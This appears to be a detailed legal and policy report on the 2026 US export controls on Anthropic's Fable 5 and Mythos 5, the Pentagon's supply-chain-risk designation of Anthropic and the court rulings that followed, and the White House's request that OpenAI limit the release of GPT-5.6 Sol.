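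On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a licence to share Mythos 5 with a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Lutnick cited "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not mention Fable 5, so the ban on that model remained in force.

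According to Semafor, US officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern was unrelated to jailbreaks. A list of approved organisations addresses it directly, because officials can leave off anyone they distrust, but does much less about a flaw in the safeguards of Fable 5, the model sold to the public. The administration may therefore have had two concerns in June and explained only one.

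Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. He based the decision on a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, and on promises from Anthropic. According to Baran, the company agreed to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Commerce can restore the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

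The technical changes were much smaller. Anthropic added the new classifier and began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic's tests, the jailbreak Amazon found would score very low on the first criterion. But a developer has an obvious incentive to give jailbreaks of its own product low scores, so the scores would be more credible if someone else assigned them.

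Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that its secretary had treated as grounds for a worldwide ban. Anthropic's promises then look like the more important part of the settlement, and Steptoe, a law firm, said that Fable's return "has conditions". President Trump had made government review of new models voluntary on June 2, but four weeks later Anthropic was cooperating under a threat that Commerce would bring back the ban. That threat also covered how Anthropic handled models it had not yet released.

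A more charitable reading is that officials had to judge an unfamiliar weakness quickly, and withdrew the order once they had tested a repair and knew they would hear about the next problem. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, cited the two weeks as evidence that the department had worked fast. The published terms don't show which reading is right, because Lutnick never said publicly what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

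### Whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it

Almost everything in the order depended on treating access to a hosted model as an export, which Commerce had never done before. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Lutnick had stretched laws about the transfer of technology to target "the mere usage" of a model.

Under BIS's definition in *Release*, technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or receives it in a spoken or written exchange. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets a reply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because potential access alone reveals nothing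 about the technology.

Businesses had relied on similar advice for years. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a customer's use of cloud software from abroad is not an export if the seller hands over no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency may change how it interprets a regulation, but it usually explains why, and a confidential letter to one company is a poor way to do that.

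Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If users can copy much of what a model does by questioning it, access begins to look like a transfer. The Harvard essay compares distillation to working backwards from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, to the source code that a programmer wrote. Engineers can sometimes do this, slowly and with difficulty, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The possibility of laborious copying therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make access a transfer.

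The comparison is good but imperfect, since laboratories apparently do distil models and Congress may want to stop them. But distillation takes an enormous volume of requests, so a control aimed at it would limit heavy automated use and would not need to stop a Canadian programmer from asking Fable 5 a single question.

Rozenshtein described another argument Commerce could make. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote a foreign user instructions for building such a tool, the answer might be controlled technology, and sending it would plainly be a release. This argument avoids the dispute about weights. It also explains why Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while he thought the Pentagon's supply chain designation of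 Anthropic was legally dubious.

However, Rozenshtein's theory supports a much narrower order than the one Anthropic received, because it covers only dangerous answers, and most people use a general-purpose model for other things. He acknowledged that a complete ban on foreign access would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on the facts that Sacks and Anthropic disputed. Rozenshtein was also writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, so he had to guess at its reasoning. The Harvard essay, written with the letter available, notes that Lutnick had restricted the models themselves. Lutnick didn't mention their outputs or name any controlled item that they might help someone build.

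The two analyses are closer than the phrases "facially plausible" and, in the essay, "novel and uncertain" suggest. Rozenshtein, too, thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. Under both analyses, Commerce can probably restrict foreign access to the weights, which are the actual technology. That restriction would cover Anthropic employees who handle the weights and are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The part of the order with the strongest legal basis therefore did the least to keep a hacker away from Fable 5.

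In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to items that its regulations already cover. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats it as a sign that existing law doesn't give BIS this power, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that BIS already had. That inference is reasonable, but the bill is only modest evidence for it, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about an existing power, and one chamber's vote in 2026 can't change what Congress meant in 2018.

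### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Even if access to a model is an export, Commerce needed a provision that allowed it to restrict this one. Lutnick cited section 744.22 of the regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code.

Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, according to BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. BIS can send an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach one of those countries' military intelligence services. Lutnick used this power to restrict everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident.

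The word "diversion" in the section gives him an argument, because a Russian intelligence officer could pose as a customer in Portugal or Japan. The section applies to these intelligence services wherever they are located, so if Anthropic can't tell such an officer from a real customer, any foreign account carries some risk. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about them.

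But if this reasoning were enough, the list of countries would hardly limit officials' power. Anyone can pass on almost any digital product, so officials could use section 744.22 to control all of them worldwide. The section also defines military-intelligence use narrowly, as developing, operating or maintaining weapons and other listed military items, or building something into them, to support a military intelligence service. Finding bugs in a company's software doesn't obviously qualify, and the Harvard essay notes that Lutnick never identified the military uses he had in mind. Mayer Brown called it "without precedent" to rest a requirement covering every foreign person on these grounds.

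Section 4817 has no such list. It covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, a description that fits frontier AI fairly well. It lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls on them and gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example, so Congress plainly expected letters like Lutnick's. Officials deciding how strict a control should be must consider which countries already face restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. Treating Canada and Russia alike fits poorly with that requirement, though the section doesn't forbid it.

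The procedural difficulty is that the interim controls apply to technology the government has already identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process before acting on Fable 5. If it hadn't, Lutnick would have to argue that "interim" controls may come before the identification. The text supports this reading somewhat, because an interim control that had to wait for public comments would be of little use in an emergency. But the statute refers to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which seems to require the identification first.

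Section 744.22 lets BIS act by letter without identifying a new technology, but only against a particular foreign threat. Section 4817 can apply worldwide, but apparently only after a public process. Lutnick needed to act both quickly and worldwide, and citing the two provisions in the same letter doesn't obviously allow that. Neither provision makes using a model an export, either.

The secretary also may not use section 4817 to control anything protected by section 1702(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts "informational materials" such as books and films from the president's sanctions. Congress wrote this protection into section 4817, although the Harvard essay treats export-control law as lacking it. Nobody knows whether a model's answers qualify, but the argument that they do is serious, because federal judges relied on the same protection in 2020 when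 they blocked President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used an exception for software that is already widely available. This argument seems weaker, because Anthropic's main defence is that users never receive the model, and it would struggle to show that it had already published the model to them.

A different law might not have served the government any better. The Treasury Department already uses the emergency-powers law to bar some cloud services to Russia, so it has a stronger claim to control services than Commerce does. But that law's protection for informational materials would apply directly, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Within export law, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it under a temporary public category for items not yet on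 the main list, so that developers would know in advance which models the control covered.

### What a court could review

Export controls are harder to challenge in court than most federal agency decisions. People normally sue agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a judge strike down a decision that is arbitrary or lacks evidence. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything Commerce does under the 2018 Act from the APA's rules on public comment and judicial review. The 1979 statute that preceded the 2018 Act also kept Commerce's decisions out of ordinary judicial review, and according to the National Academies it was the only major export-control law to do so.

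Section 4821 takes away an important claim from companies that suspect favouritism. Under the ordinary rules, a company could ask the government to produce the record behind its decision and explain why it had treated similar products differently. The section does not remove the separate notice-and-comment requirement in section 4817, which comes from the 2018 Act itself. Constitutional claims also survive, so a developer could still argue that officials had punished it for its speech.

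A challenger can also argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it. In Federal Express v. Department of Commerce (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed such claims despite the exemption, but only for obvious violations of the statute, and FedEx lost. Later that month, the same court ruled against Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that wanted to be removed from a trade blacklist. In a 2025 case, the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

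In an ordinary case, a judge would look for the best reading of "release", and Commerce would probably lose. Under the stricter standard, the department needs only a reading that is not clearly wrong, so one that Rozenshtein calls "facially plausible" might be enough. A challenger's strongest argument would probably be that Commerce skipped the identification process, if it did, because the statute sets out that step specifically.

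A developer could also challenge an export control under the major questions doctrine, though it could not be very confident of winning. The doctrine, set out by the Supreme Court in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a new power of great economic and political significance. Commerce's action seems to raise a major question, because the department claimed to control who may use a product that, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of people could use, and it relied on definitions that it had previously read the other way. But the Court developed the doctrine in disputes over domestic regulation, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) that it does not extend to national security, where Congress usually means to leave the president room to act. In Learning Resources v. Trump (2026), the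 Court ruled that the emergency-powers law did not allow the president's tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software and employs developers in Canada, filed suit in the federal district court in Washington on June 23 (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026; The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called "integral" to its product (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act and that the order restricted informational materials.

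Lutnick lifted the last of the controls seven days later, and no ruling in the case appears to have been reported. The government would have a good argument that the case was moot, since Legion had its model back. Legion could respond by citing FBI v. Fikre (2024), in which the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they would never put him back on. Lutnick expressly kept the power to restore the controls on Fable 5. But a small company that has its model back has little reason to pay for years of litigation, and the same would be true of other customers after any short ban. Commerce could keep using a legally doubtful power for a long time by withdrawing each order before a judge ruled on it.

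Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Commerce has used the power on a model since. The government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on June 26 through a request rather than an order. But "is informed" letters are private, and the public learned of Anthropic's only because the company announced it and Bloomberg obtained a copy. A developer that received one before a launch could agree to the government's terms and postpone the release, and its customers might never learn why.

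## Exclusion from government supply chains and the Anthropic court cases

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 through a private letter in June. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic more than three months earlier, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on social media, and the lawsuits that followed put much of the government's reasoning on the public record. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic would not let the armed forces use Claude for everything the law allows, not that Claude was too dangerous to release, so its position was nearly the opposite of the Commerce Department's.

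The two federal courts that reviewed Anthropic's exclusion from military work reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

A department that is unhappy with a supplier normally lets the contract end. It can also debar the supplier from government work, usually after giving notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth instead used two laws that Congress wrote to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, described the newer law as "rarely used".

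Section 3252 of title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised electronics industry gave attackers a way into military networks. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both require a written finding that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but they differ in other ways that mattered in court.

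| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Defense, after consulting procurement officials | The head of an agency |
| What counts as a supply chain risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
| Notice | The Secretary must explain the decision to committees of Congress; the statute doesn't require advance notice to the supplier | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires immediate action |
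| Reach | Supplies for the Pentagon's national security systems, including those from subcontractors | The agency's own contracts, and subcontracts for work on them |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Both laws cover what goes into the government's systems and work. Suppose a company builds radar for the Navy and uses Claude to run its payroll. The Pentagon could use either law to keep Claude out of the radar, but neither seems to give it authority over the payroll.

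### From "all lawful uses" to the ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and before March 2026 it had never identified the company as a supply chain risk.

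In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

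On January 9, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too, at least formally. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If that is true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do with Claude than about who had the right to decide.

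Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and indispensable to it.

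Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that relied on it. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon in a post to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

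The Pentagon prepared the paperwork afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The district court dates this order to March 5, and the D.C. Circuit dates it to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

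### OpenAI's Pentagon deal

Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safety measures in that deal "safety theater" and said the government disfavoured Anthropic because the company hadn't supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines.

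The deal is fairly weak evidence of favouritism, although its timing looks suspicious. A buyer that has just dropped one supplier needs another, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. If OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had an ordinary commercial reason to prefer it. The deal would be much stronger evidence if the Pentagon had granted OpenAI binding limits that it denied to Anthropic. Amodei argued that OpenAI's protections meant very little, which suggests that the Pentagon had not done so.

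Anthropic's loss of the contract is easier to explain commercially than the rest of its treatment. The Pentagon could have signed with OpenAI without calling Anthropic a threat to national security.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. One suit went to that court. The other went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco and covered the designation under section 3252 and the two social media posts.

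Lin blocked all three measures on March 26 while the case continued. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she said the law did not support the "Orwellian notion" that an American company could become a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other exclusion. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. MeriTalk reported that contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts.

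In her final ruling, on August 27, Lin called the broad measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless". She granted summary judgment, which means she found no factual dispute serious enough to need a trial. On the constitutional claims, she considered sworn statements and emails as well as the government's official record.

Lin's finding of retaliation relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael's memo described a "potentially manageable" business negotiation that became an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic had used the talks for publicity. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without publicity. Lin didn't believe this, because the same restrictions had been in force for two years without signs of distrust. She found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the newspapers.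 The government had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the clause would not have protected the company.

Michael had warned of sabotage, saying that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that a deployed model doesn't change by itself. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new model before anyone uses it. Michael repeated his warning in a sworn statement on March 17 but had dropped it by March 24, and the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a future version, so it had time to hear Anthropic's side before acting. On that basis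 she found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

She also found that the designation failed under section 3252. She read the law as targeting covert attacks by adversaries, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. Hegseth had stated that milder measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating against the company he was assessing.

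Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown that he clearly exceeded his powers. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

Michael's friendly email of March 4 was some of the most damaging evidence against the government, because officials rarely negotiate with a company they believe will sabotage their software. Lin thought the email was evidence of retaliation, in which the government would punish Anthropic in public and then quietly make a deal. But the email also fits a simpler explanation, that the Pentagon used the designation to pressure Anthropic into accepting its clause. That motive would be different from both punishing speech and fearing sabotage. The insults in the two posts, and Hegseth's statement that his decision was final, fit Lin's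 explanation better.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713 and upheld it on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk the statute covers. The court also gave the Pentagon extra deference because the case involved a national security assessment, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

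The statutory argument was about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intentions. Anthropic said it does, since the definition begins with sabotage and malicious functions. The majority disagreed and looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", because it read "manipulate" and "deny" in senses that don't involve a motive. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something.

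If the law is about sabotage, Anthropic's best evidence is that it cannot interfere with a deployed model. That evidence hardly helps if the law is about control, because Anthropic trains some refusals into Claude before delivery, and Claude can then refuse a task without further intervention. Katsas noted that such restrictions had stopped government users more than once. Lin's opinion describes a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

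Katsas also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. He said the dispute had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin had treated the episode as minor. In her account, an Anthropic executive raised a question with a military software vendor, the company took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection. Both accounts may be accurate, because Amodei's assurance settled the question for that operation but not for future ones.

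The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. It found that the Pentagon had not violated due process, because it had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and then let the company contest them.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In her dissent, she used the same methods of interpretation as the majority, along with the statute's history, and concluded that Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is doing something different. She warned that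 under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable would be "not only a risk but a certainty".

Her warning is persuasive because commercial software comes with many kinds of limits. A mapping company whose licence forbids using its maps to aim weapons "declines to allow" something, and so does a software company that switches off a product when the subscription ends. The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but very few suppliers would fall outside the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

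On the other hand, Congress wrote "an adversary" into the 2010 law and "any person" into the 2018 law. This difference alone might well suggest that Congress meant the newer law to be broader. To answer this, Henderson would have to rely on the surrounding words "sabotage" and "maliciously", which both suggest a hostile person.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The difference in wording could explain why one designation failed and the other survived. Section 3252, which Lin applied, uses the words "adversary" and "subvert", while the statute Katsas applied has the vaguer "any person" and "manipulate". If that were the only disagreement, the two rulings could be consistent.

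But the two statutes don't explain why the courts split over free speech, because the same First Amendment applies to both. The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, whereas Lin attributed the measures to its public criticism. Hegseth's post complained about both, so each had evidence to cite. Katsas's summary of the company's speech mentions its support for regulation, which it had expressed for years before the ban. Lin focused on Amodei's public statements about the contract dispute. The last of these came a day before the ban, so it fits the timing much better.

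The scope of each case probably mattered too. Lin judged measures that included a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, and she inferred the motive partly from their breadth. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from Pentagon work, which looks much more like a purchasing decision. The courts also applied different tests. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the Pentagon.

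The rulings on notice are the hardest to reconcile. Lin relied on *Hesai*, which the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days before her ruling. It held that, without a specific need for urgency, the Pentagon must disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a response before labelling a company a "Chinese military company". Section 4713 permits delayed notice in an urgent case, and the country was at war. However, the Pentagon had argued with Anthropic over the clause for months and gave itself half a year to stop using Claude, so it is hard to see why a week's notice would have been dangerous. Anthropic received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration only around June 4, three months after the exclusion began, according to the court record kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

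According to CCIA, Henderson's dissent dealt entirely with the meaning of the statute. So although one federal judge found retaliation, none of the three judges who heard Anthropic's appeal has published any support for that finding.

### The strongest case for each side

The government has a serious argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. An army plans operations around its tools and needs to know they will work. Michael swore that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably hear it as a private company's veto over a military operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, made a similar point. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted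 that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

This argument also gives the Pentagon a reason to restrict its contractors. If it only stopped buying Claude directly, it could still end up using Claude in a contractor's targeting software, under the same terms. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, but the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and Claude might qualify as one. Huamani reported that government lawyers also argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware. Testing can show that a model usually performs a task, but not that it will never refuse.

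Anthropic's best answer is that the Pentagon knew about the restrictions, worked with them for two years and could have ended the arrangement at any time with the company's help. If the terms had become unacceptable, the Pentagon could have bought another model and told its contractors to use software without such restrictions in military operations. It could have put the same condition on every AI supplier without calling any of them a threat. That would have met nearly all of the Pentagon's need for reliable tools, so it is difficult to see what the designation added apart from harm to Anthropic.

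The government's later interest in Mythos Preview counts against the fear of sabotage. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model, and the White House discussed working with Anthropic on it. This interest does less to weaken the argument about reliability, because an agency can sensibly use a model to find bugs in its own software while refusing to let soldiers depend on it in combat.

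### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

Lin distinguished between the government's "contractual" power as a buyer and its "sovereign" power over the public. The government has more freedom as a buyer, much as an employer can limit what employees say at work. She held that the measures against Anthropic were sovereign because they went far beyond ending a contract and were meant to make an example of the company.

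The Pentagon was clearly acting as a buyer when it stopped using Claude. A rule barring contractors from using Claude in their military work is also fairly close to a buyer's choice, since buyers often specify what goes into the things they pay for. Both restrictions serve the military's need for reliable tools.

Trump's directive is harder to justify by a military need for unrestricted software, because it permanently banned Anthropic from agencies that have nothing to do with war. The Federal Housing Finance Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services were among those that moved to stop using Claude.

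Hegseth's boycott order went furthest, because it would have forced the radar company to choose between selling to the Navy and keeping its payroll software. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the order, then argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. But he never withdrew it, and Lin noted that the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by not renewing contracts with companies that disobeyed.

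An exclusion can also deter customers it doesn't legally cover. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't a military customer. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers. The government pointed out that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force.

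Because of these effects, the D.C. Circuit's broad definition matters to every frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both build safeguards into their models, so under the majority's reading either could probably count as a supply chain risk once the Pentagon objects to what its model refuses to do. The Pentagon could then exclude one company but not the other under the same statutory language.

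### Where the cases stand

The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon work but free to sell to everyone else. Lin's judgment was still in effect when the D.C. Circuit ruled, according to ABC News. The government had appealed her March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Observers expected the government to appeal the August judgment too, but no such appeal appears to have been reported.

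In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. That is a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few of these requests. If the full court rehears the case and adopts Henderson's reading, it could strike down the exclusion without deciding whether Hegseth retaliated.

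## Voluntary pre-release review and government-approved customer lists

The Pentagon and the Commerce Department both put their measures against Anthropic in writing, which let the company publish them, negotiate over them and, in the Pentagon's case, challenge them in court. Officials can also restrict a model just by asking the developer, as the White House did in late June when it asked OpenAI to temporarily keep GPT-5.6 Sol from the general public. OpenAI agreed. Officials were then still building the voluntary review system that President Trump had ordered three weeks earlier.

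### The June 2 order

Trump had declined to sign a stricter draft in May, which would have given the government 90 days with a new model, according to Tom's Hardware. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that he postponed the signing because he worried such a policy could weaken America's technological lead. The version he signed less than two weeks later cut the period to 30 days.

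The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related work. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes after consulting other officials. The test measures only cyber abilities, so being able to help someone build a pathogen would not make a model covered.

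The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

Under the order's text, the 30-day limit applies to the period before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. PBS and several other outlets instead described it as a review of up to a month before public release. The order sets no limit on the length of the partner stage, and therefore none on how long the public may have to wait.

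The order's refusal to create a licensing or preclearance requirement applies only to the section on frontier models, and another section leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. Commerce probably didn't violate the order when it restricted Fable 5 ten days later under export-control law, although the restriction made the order's promise of voluntary review less reassuring. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so if officials kept a model for 50 days, the developer could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

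Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system by executive order, since he would have needed authority from Congress and the courts would quickly have stopped him. That makes a request more attractive to officials, because if the company agrees, there is no permit requirement for a court to strike down.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff about the request on Wednesday, June 24. It came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

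When OpenAI released the model to about 20 customers on June 26, it said publicly that it had "shared" their participation with the government. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Altman's account implies that each customer needed government permission, while the public statement implies only that OpenAI told officials who the customers were. His account is probably closer to the truth, because he had little reason to exaggerate the government's control to his own employees.

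He also called the limited launch "bad news" in a public post and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to AsiaOne, and that it expected to widen access within weeks.

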